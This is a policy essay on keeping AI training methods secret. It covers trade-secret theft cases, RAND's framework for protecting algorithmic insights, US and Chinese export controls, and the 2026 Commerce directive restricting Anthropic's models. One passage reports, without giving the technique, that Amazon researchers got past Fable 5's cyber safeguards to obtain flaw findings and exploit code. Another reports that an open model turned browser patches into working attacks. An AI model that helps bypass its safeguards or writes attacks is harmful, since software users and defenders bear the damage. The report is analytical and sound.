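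A downloadable model's files show its design but not its training data or procedure, so a competitor learns much less from an open model with no technical report than from DeepSeek-V3, which came with one.

This openness may not last. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both "open source and openness" and "security and controllability", and Webster concludes that Beijing has yet to decide how to balance them. Company policies are changing too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Alibaba leaning towards closed releases, and Baidu giving up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. Meta, whose openness about Llama 3 made Barnett's study possible, offered its April 2026 model Muse Spark only through its own servers, though it reportedly planned to release open versions eventually.

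### How long an unpublished method stays exclusive

Two cases give a rough idea of how quickly rivals can match a method that its inventor has not fully explained. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining its training method, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is partly a guess.

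DeepSeek may have been working on similar ideas before September 2024, so four months is not a reliable measure of how long it took to copy OpenAI. OpenAI had already given its rivals an important clue by showing that the approach worked. DeepSeek then published its own method, so OpenAI's secrecy no longer kept the approach from others.

Learning a method is only part of catching up. Epoch AI points out that if a company understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, it might still need three months to train a model of its own. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to find out what works even when they copy others. Epoch AI doubts that copying and invention can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

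Statistical evidence also suggests that compute matters most at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on one demanding multiple-choice test. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models, while methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed modest score fell 50-fold over about two years, with industry-wide progress and individual companies' advantages contributing about equally.

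Restricting publication could therefore slow the spread of moderately capable models more than it would affect competition to build the best one. The study cannot show by how much, because its measure of shared progress includes ideas that spread when employees changed jobs, and its measure of company advantage includes better data and possibly gains from tuning models for this sort of test.

Comparisons between open and closed models give a broader measure of the delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months in October 2025 and by four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

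These gaps are between whole models, and a developer can narrow them without learning any secret method, for instance by training on a stronger model's outputs. They are still far shorter than the three to five years that Union Carbide thought American know-how would save a country building centrifuges. If an AI company's methods give it a lead of less than a year, the government would have to identify and classify each method within weeks to gain much from secrecy.

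The gap may be longer for dangerous skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, and in October Epoch AI estimated six to seven months. Epoch AI used Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading open model in that comparison, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Software companies with access to a closed model could have spent the preceding six months finding and fixing such flaws.

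## Theft of AI methods and the cost of protecting them

AI companies that stop publishing their methods still have employees who know them. Three recent American cases concern people accused of taking or trying to get such knowledge. Only one had led to a conviction by early December 2026, and that case was about data-centre technology more than training methods.

### Files from Google's data centres

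Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said that he began stealing files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. Some were blueprints for chips meant to reduce Google's reliance on Nvidia.

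According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer. By then he had founded an AI company in Shanghai, and prosecutors said he had told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

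Google missed these uploads for months. According to the 2024 indictment, it found them only after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes four counts of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors expanded the charges in February 2025, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage.

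A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had cited China's national policies to investors. He had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, saying he planned to help China build internationally competitive computing power. On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled the evidence insufficient and threw out the seven espionage counts, but upheld the theft counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

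On this reading, an engineer who steals for a private foreign company commits ordinary theft, even if that company's government could later demand the files. A security agency would worry about this kind of theft as well as theft for a foreign government.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the court had scheduled Ding's sentencing for 1 September and that he was appealing by October. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities tied to that firm. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The department accuses all five of taking part in or supporting a significant theft of trade secrets, but the jury's verdict concerned only Ding.

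### A recorder in a meeting room

The second case has not reached trial. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations against an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans. They concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. Prosecutors say security cameras recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use the room.

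OpenAI then put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, the camera filmed him checking the place where the recorder had been. The company said it had also used its own AI models to study the device and trace it to him. OpenAI fired him, and agents arrested him on 9 October. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

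The director of the FBI said that the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. Prosecutors have charged the former OpenAI engineer with only one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and not with espionage or trade-secret theft. He pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*).

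On 24 November a magistrate judge released him on a $1 million bond. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), the defence told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. News reports differ on the judge's reason for the release. 凤凰网 reported that the judge saw no imminent flight risk, while The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributed the release to insufficient evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia.

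Nobody has shown in court that the engineer planted the device or that any secret left the building. A charge of intercepting conversations does not require prosecutors to prove what the executives discussed, so OpenAI can help convict him without identifying its secrets.

### An engineer who changed employers

Most AI companies will more often face the third kind of dispute, in which an employee leaves for a competitor. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer in a federal court in California, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI. According to the complaint, he admitted taking files when the company confronted him. As a precaution, the judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, without finding that the allegations were true.

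xAI sued OpenAI itself the following month, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that suit, with permission to file it again, because xAI had described the conduct of its former employees but no misconduct by OpenAI.

The three cases involve four legal claims, and each requires different proof:

| Claim | What the accuser must prove | Most a court can impose |
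|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | Theft of a trade secret, intending or knowing that it would benefit a foreign government | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count |
| Theft of trade secrets | Theft for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that it would injure the owner | 10 years and $250,000 per count |
| Interception of conversations | Deliberate use of a device, or an attempt to use one, to record other people's private talk | 5 years and $250,000 |
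| Civil misappropriation | That the defendant probably obtained, disclosed or used a trade secret improperly | Damages and an order to stop |

### What trade-secret law leaves open

American law protects information as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Published methods do not qualify, so trade secret law does not stop anyone from using the methods that Meta and DeepSeek described in their reports. A company that guards a method carelessly may also lose this protection.

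Companies can bring civil claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, but the act does not treat independent discovery or reverse engineering (working out a method by studying the finished product) as improper. If DeepSeek independently worked out how to train a reasoning model, OpenAI has no claim, however much its method cost to develop. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, makes no exception for independent discovery.

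What a departing employee remembers is harder to protect. A memorized trade secret is still a trade secret, but courts let employees keep their general skill and experience, and there is no exact line between the two. Suppose a company runs 40 large experiments and 38 of them fail. One of its engineers moves to a competitor and, whenever a colleague proposes one of the 38, suggests trying something else. The competitor saves months of chip time without receiving any files, and the first company may never find out.

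The 2016 Act also forbids judges to restrict someone's new job merely because of what that person knows. California, where many of the largest AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. These rules protect workers and help useful knowledge spread between companies. They also mean that a company cannot keep a method to itself by stopping the people who know it from joining a competitor.

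The courts are also slow. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026, more than three and a half years after his uploads began in May 2022. Comparisons of open and closed models suggest that a lead in AI lasts less than a year, so a conviction can punish the thief and may deter others but comes too late to protect the lead.

### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

Courts usually act after a secret has been stolen, so companies depend on their own security. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a framework for protecting algorithmic insights. It builds on an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights.

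Model weights are a large file. A company can keep them on a few servers and forbid anyone to copy them to a laptop, which removes many risks at once. An insight, however, may exist as code, as a page in a design document and in the memories of a dozen people. Some insights take thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. They give the example of the Transformer's central idea, which an employee could have revealed in conversation at a party.

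Someone who steals a model's weights can run it immediately but gains only that model. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. So a stolen method may be worth more than stolen weights to a well-equipped state, and almost nothing to a small criminal group unless it can sell the method.

A company may protect its model weights and its insights to different standards. In one of RAND's examples, a company guards its weights against leading state agencies but its insights only against ordinary professional hackers, because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted.

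### Five levels of protection

RAND's framework has five levels, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it and those RAND recommends for weights.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
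| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal sensitivity labels; separate compartments; an insider-threat programme; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A state agency using 100 specialists for a year and up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the outside; shielded rooms; rules on foreign travel; remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | A state's highest-priority operation, with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

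The first two levels are mostly good practice that many AI companies may already follow. Level 3 resembles the security that defence contractors use, and it is the lowest level meant to stop an insider such as Ding. Its measures include software that detects sensitive data leaving the company's systems.

Levels 4 and 5 would change how a laboratory works. At level 4, researchers would have to report certain relationships, follow company rules on publications and social media, and take compulsory holidays so that colleagues could notice anything odd while they were away. At level 5, researchers could discuss the most sensitive insights only in approved buildings, and the company would enforce the rules even if a critical system had failed. Secure sites and vetting programmes can take years to set up, and some measures may be impossible without government help. Even with all these measures,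 RAND says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

The framework is organised around compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. The practice becomes stricter as the levels rise:

1. At level 2, managers informally share sensitive work only with the teams that need it.
2. At level 3, the company defines compartments, lists who may enter each one and has them sign separate confidentiality agreements.
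3. At level 4, encryption and the computers' own operating systems keep the compartments apart, so that even an administrator in one cannot read files in another.
4. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

Compartments are meant to limit what any one person can give away. If a foreign agency places an employee inside a company at level 4, that person should learn about only one area of research. Compartments work less well for a short insight, which a company cannot usefully divide. The company can only limit how many people know the insight, and all the engineers who train the models may need to know it.

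### What compartments cost research

A laboratory of 60 researchers contains 1,770 pairs of people who could discuss their work. If managers divide the researchers into three compartments of 20, only 570 of those pairs can still talk freely. A disloyal employee then has access to roughly a third of the work, but about two-thirds of the possible conversations are lost. Most of those conversations would have been of little use, but nobody can identify the few useful ones in advance. Leo Szilard made the same complaint about compartments in the wartime bomb project.

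Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that the strictest rule is particularly hard on AI research, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. The 20 experts they consulted disagreed most about measures that would damage productivity and collaboration, though neither side generally denied the danger of theft or the harm that strong security could do to research. The panel included many security specialists but only one expert in AI research, so its views are better evidence about how to keep secrets than about how secrecy would affect a laboratory.

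The argument for protecting methods, even when doing so slows researchers down, is that an unprotected lead will not last. A company may spend billions of dollars on experiments to find a handful of methods that work, and a competitor who obtains them avoids most of that expense. The competitor can also build on them, so the company's loss grows over later models.

As a rough example, suppose a company is six months ahead, and its rival would still need three months to train a model after learning the company's methods. A complete leak would then shorten the company's lead by three months. If strict compartments slow its research by 20 per cent, the company loses 2.4 months of progress a year. Even if the compartments prevent every leak, they are worth having only if the chance of a complete leak that year is above 80 per cent. If they slow research by 5 per cent, the threshold falls to 20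 per cent.

The 20 and 5 per cent figures are invented, and nobody has published a good measurement of the real figure. The calculation also leaves out repeated leaks, which would strengthen the case for compartments, and any harm outsiders might do with a stolen method. Lighter measures, such as better exit procedures, impose so little burden that the first objection barely applies to them.

Whether a method is worth protecting depends largely on how long it would stay secret anyway. A shielded room makes little sense for a method that a competitor will probably find within weeks. RAND's framework sets out what protection an insight would need against a given attacker, but by design it leaves companies to decide which insights deserve it. It also takes no position on whether society would be better off if a general improvement in AI stayed secret or spread.

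RAND suggests that techniques for improving a model after its main training, or while it is running, may need special attention. They are often cheap, so a small team could use them to make a freely downloadable model more capable. A company deciding for itself might protect them less than its expensive training methods, because a large competitor would gain more from the training methods. A government worried about misuse by small groups could reasonably do the opposite.

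## Export controls on AI models and algorithms

Companies protect their methods for their own reasons and may choose to publish them, so a government that wants to keep AI technology from a foreign rival needs its own powers. The United States has mostly used export controls, which it has applied to chips, finished models and one narrow type of software. It has left general AI research open under a policy that dates from 1985.

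### The 1985 policy on open research

In the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American universities. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the physicist Dale Corson, examined the problem in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of Western technology, but that universities and open science had supplied very little of it. The panel advised the government to leave university research alone unless a technology met four conditions:

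1. It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between the basic science and its application.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries that protect it equally well.

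AI efficiency research easily meets the first condition, because Google was using a Transformer in its search engine 28 months after publishing the design. Whether it meets the second and third is arguable, because a cheaper training method improves every kind of model. The research fails the fourth, because several of the methods Barnett traced came from China.

For technologies that met all four conditions, the panel proposed restrictions short of classification, such as keeping some foreign nationals off a project or asking researchers to send the government a copy of a paper when they submitted it to a journal. President Reagan did not adopt this middle category. Under his National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), signed on 21 September 1985, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the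 government has to use classification. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development.

Agencies must consider classification before they award a grant and review the work periodically afterwards. An agency that pays a university to study cheaper AI training can therefore classify the project, which limits it to people with clearances, or leave it open. It cannot fund the work as open research and then quietly ask the researchers to withhold the best result. This rule protects researchers from vague pressure, but it also forces officials to judge a project's importance early, when they know least about it.

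The directive permits restrictions that Congress has written into law, so it does not displace the Atomic Energy Act or the export-control statutes. It also covers only federally funded research. Companies pay for most large AI experiments themselves, so the policy that has kept university research open does not protect those experiments.

### When an unpublished method counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on civilian technology with military uses, contain a similar exemption. They do not apply to information that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, such as a paper on a public website or a talk at an open conference. They also exempt technology that arises from fundamental research, if the researchers are free to publish it and intend to. A company laboratory can qualify, but the regulations apply to any result the company decides to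 keep proprietary.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies now publish less of their research, so Commerce could control more of their methods. Google put the Transformer beyond the reach of the regulations by publishing it in 2017, but an unpublished training method for its current models has no such protection. Google may still be able to share that method without a licence, because the need for one depends on whether officials have listed the technology, where it is going and who will receive it. General AI training methods are not on the list.

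If officials did list such a method, they could restrict who worked on it inside an American laboratory. Sharing it with a foreign colleague would be a deemed export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the destination is the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. If Commerce required a licence to send a training method to China, a laboratory with 60 researchers, ten of them Chinese citizens on temporary visas, would have to obtain licences for those ten or keep the method from them. The laboratory could also publish the method, which would end the licence requirement but make the method available to everyone in China.

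The Commerce Department once considered listing AI methods by type. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify emerging technologies essential to national security, and to weigh how far other countries had developed a technology, what a control would do to American research, and whether the control would work. In November 2018, the department asked for comments on possible categories, including neural networks, reinforcement learning and computer vision. Universities and companies warned that such broad terms would cover much ordinary research.

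In January 2020 the US Commerce Department listed only a narrow type of software, which helps users train neural networks to find objects in satellite and drone images. The control covered an application with an obvious military use but not the underlying method.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first tried to control advanced AI models in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, mainly limited chip sales, but it also added a control-list entry for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company running 10,000 H100 chips at their full rated speed would need nearly four months to perform that many operations.

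Under the control described in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, developers could not have sent the weights to China, Russia or other countries under an American arms embargo. In most other countries, only companies based in the United States or close allies could have stored them, in data centres that met strict security standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covered weights produced abroad in data centres that used advanced American chips.

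The rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. The four governments that agreed to classify centrifuge research in 1960 used a similar test, restricting only machines better than those already described in journals.

The threshold was about 1,000 times the computation used in the Chinchilla experiments and 2.5 million times that used in the Transformer paper, so it would not have covered the development of either method. The only provision on methods would have required companies that wanted standing permission to receive advanced chips to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as strictly as model weights. But the same guidelines did not prevent companies from intentionally publishing weights, data or code, so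 each company would still have decided what to keep secret.

Efficiency research would have weakened the rule. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year could be matched next year by one that needs about 7 × 10²⁵, which the rule would not cover. Officials could lower the threshold every year, but the rule would then cover more and more ordinary companies.

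The rule never took practical effect, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to The Washington Times (2025), which also reported vehement opposition from the chip industry. Most of these complaints were about the limits on chips, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of whether a control on weights alone would have survived.

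The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) records that BIS removed it on 19 November 2026.

### The letter to Anthropic

By then the government had restricted two AI models by another route. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

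At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence for any export or foreign transfer of two of its models, and to let any foreign person use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing access for all its customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

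Lutnick had sent what officials call an "is-informed" letter. BIS can use one to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something that previously needed none. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip and chip-equipment makers about particular Chinese customers, and has sometimes followed them with public rules. It does not have to invite comments first. Kessler later told Congress that this letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

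Lutnick cited two legal grounds, a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. He described that same danger, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Mayer Brown saw some factual basis for this fear but no precedent for using those provisions against every foreign person worldwide.

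It was also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein (2026) set out three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The legal difficulties in the last column also draw on Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review.

| What the government might control | Who would need a licence | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle the files, but no ordinary users | The weights fit the law best, but controlling them would not stop foreign customers from using the model |
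| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who receive them | Lutnick named no controlled product that the answers would help someone make or use |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user and employee | Users never see the weights or code |

Lutnick chose the broadest version. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no code or controlled technology. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it.

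Harvard Law Review considered the government's best reply, that a rival can learn from a model without seeing its weights. Through distillation, a foreign company could send millions of questions to Fable and train its own model on the answers. But under the regulations, giving a foreign colleague in the United States a finished program of the ordinary kind is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer it into something like its source code. Distillation is a real danger, but this argument would cover every capable model that foreigners can use.

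### The restriction on foreign staff

The letter imposed no limits on papers, training methods or experiments. It came closest to restricting research by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. Rozenshtein pointed out that the ban could exclude some of the people needed to fix the fault that worried the government, and that a lasting rule like this would make it hard for American companies to recruit abroad.

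A control on a training method would have a similar effect, but for much longer. Anthropic's foreign staff could still work on its other models in June, but an engineer who cannot legally know how the company trains its models can do little of the work. A deemed-export rule restricts staff by nationality, whereas RAND's strictest compartments would at least restrict them by project.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and let certain trusted partners and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said the government had approved a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed off the market for four more days because the letter did not mention it.

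### How the restriction ended

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised to give officials early access to models that advanced dangerous capabilities, to warn them quickly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government research.

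Officials and Anthropic never agreed on how serious the fault was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had produced only routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that all of them could write the same attack demonstration.

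Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models could check it. If it is right, foreign intelligence services could get whatever the letter denied them from a Chinese company. Whether a technology is available elsewhere is the sort of question Congress told officials to ask about emerging technologies. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named the Commerce Department's AI testing centre as the body that does such work. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre agreed that the company's old and new safeguards were both extremely strong.

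The letter did show that a government can recall a hosted model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, but its weights had never left the servers that ran it, so switching it off ended everyone's access within hours. Nobody could have done that with the Transformer paper or with DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone could download. A government can therefore wait much longer to control a closed model than to control a method, although waiting still has drawbacks. Anthropic said it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow flaw, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

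A customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, also sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticized the government for having no standard way to judge a model's risks and no proportionate remedy for them. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute.

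Security researchers worried about the effect on defenders. The R Street Institute, a think tank, quoted one who had reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warned that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. He cited encryption and commercial satellites as earlier examples. But he also thought unrestricted sales would put the technology in Chinese and Russian hands, and concluded that the United States would do better to outpace its rivals than to try to hold them back.

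### Voluntary review before release

President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) ten days before the letter. It asks developers to let the government examine the most capable models before release, mainly for their ability to help with cyberattacks. Developers may give officials access for up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose trusted partners for early use. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the White House postponed the signing over concerns about American competitiveness.

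The order disclaims any mandatory licence or approval, but Anthropic's experience made it look less voluntary. The company had shown Fable to the government before release and still received the letter. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, as the government had asked. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order.

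This review happens after the research is finished. Officials test what a model can do, but the developer does not have to explain how it trained the model. If a new method cut training costs fourfold, officials might see only a stronger or cheaper model, and a company could publish the method without telling them. The tests could still give officials evidence that a method works at scale if developers also disclosed how much compute they used.

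### Rented computing power

The November 2026 rule that removed the entry for model weights also added a control on the compute that research needs. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that these companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

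The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips for each data centre or linked group of centres. That would constrain a company trying to train a leading model, but it is more than enough for inventing methods. About half of the methods with known hardware in Barnett's study needed no more than eight chips. A rival could develop an efficient method on rented chips but lack the hardware to test it at full scale. Of the American measures, this one comes closest to the threshold the Energy Department used for isotope separation, because it obstructs work at scale but does not restrict small experiments.

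The bureau exempted the commercial recommender systems that shops and social media companies use because it judged that they did not pose the same threat to national security. China had put the same technology on its export-control list six years earlier.

### China's list of algorithms

China's commerce and science ministries publish a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all. In August 2020 they added several AI technologies to the group that requires permission, including Chinese speech synthesis, some speech-recognition technology, and the use of data analysis to recommend content to individual users. The last entry covered the system that chooses videos for TikTok, whose Chinese owner, ByteDance, was then under orders from President Trump to sell its American business.

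A company needs two approvals to export a restricted technology. It must first get a letter of intent from the commerce authorities, who have 30 working days to decide, before it may negotiate seriously with a foreign buyer. After signing a contract, it applies for the export licence. Officials can therefore stop a sale before the seller has explained anything technical to the buyer.

The ministries shortened the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 in December 2023 and amended it again in July 2025, when they added technology for making battery materials. Both revisions kept the entry on recommendation algorithms. That entry gave Beijing a say in the dispute over TikTok, which ended in January 2026 with a new American joint venture. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent of the venture and licensed the algorithm to it, and the venture agreed to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

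Naming an algorithm avoids some problems of a numerical threshold. ByteDance did not have to count chips or measure savings to know the entry applied to it. But officials can name only what they already know to be valuable, and TikTok had hundreds of millions of users before anyone listed its algorithm. Foreign competitors can also learn from a published list which technologies a government values most.

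The Chinese rules apply to transfers abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation, which does not obviously include publishing a paper. The 2025 catalogue has no entry for training large language models, and DeepSeek described its reasoning model in *Nature* two months after the revision. Research on listed technology has also been published. In 2022, two years after the ministries restricted recommendation algorithms, ByteDance engineers published *Monolith*, a paper on keeping a large recommendation system up to date in real time, and released some of the code.

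## Proposals to classify or restrict AI research

American and Chinese export rules mostly don't cover published AI papers, so a government would need another legal power to stop a training method from being published. The most detailed public proposals for such a power borrow from nuclear law. They come largely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett's employer, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. Its researchers think superintelligence built with today's methods could wipe out humanity, so they accept drawbacks that a reader who doubts this would not.

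### What American officials have said

The best-known report that American officials have considered classifying AI research is second-hand. In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen described meetings he had held that May with Biden administration officials. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) quotes him calling the meetings "absolutely horrifying". By his account, he told the officials that they could not restrict mathematics that was already public, and they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics behind AI if it decided it had to.

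The claim rests on Andreessen's word. TechCrunch also reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's description of the meetings. In March 2026 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, answered "True" when the old video resurfaced, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site. Sacks had not worked for Biden, so his reply adds no evidence. The history in Andreessen's remark is only partly right, since officials later declassified most of the basic physics.

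The Trump administration has kept its framework for evaluating advanced AI models secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The secrecy applies to how officials evaluate finished models, and researchers remain free to publish their methods.

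### A classification law and a draft treaty

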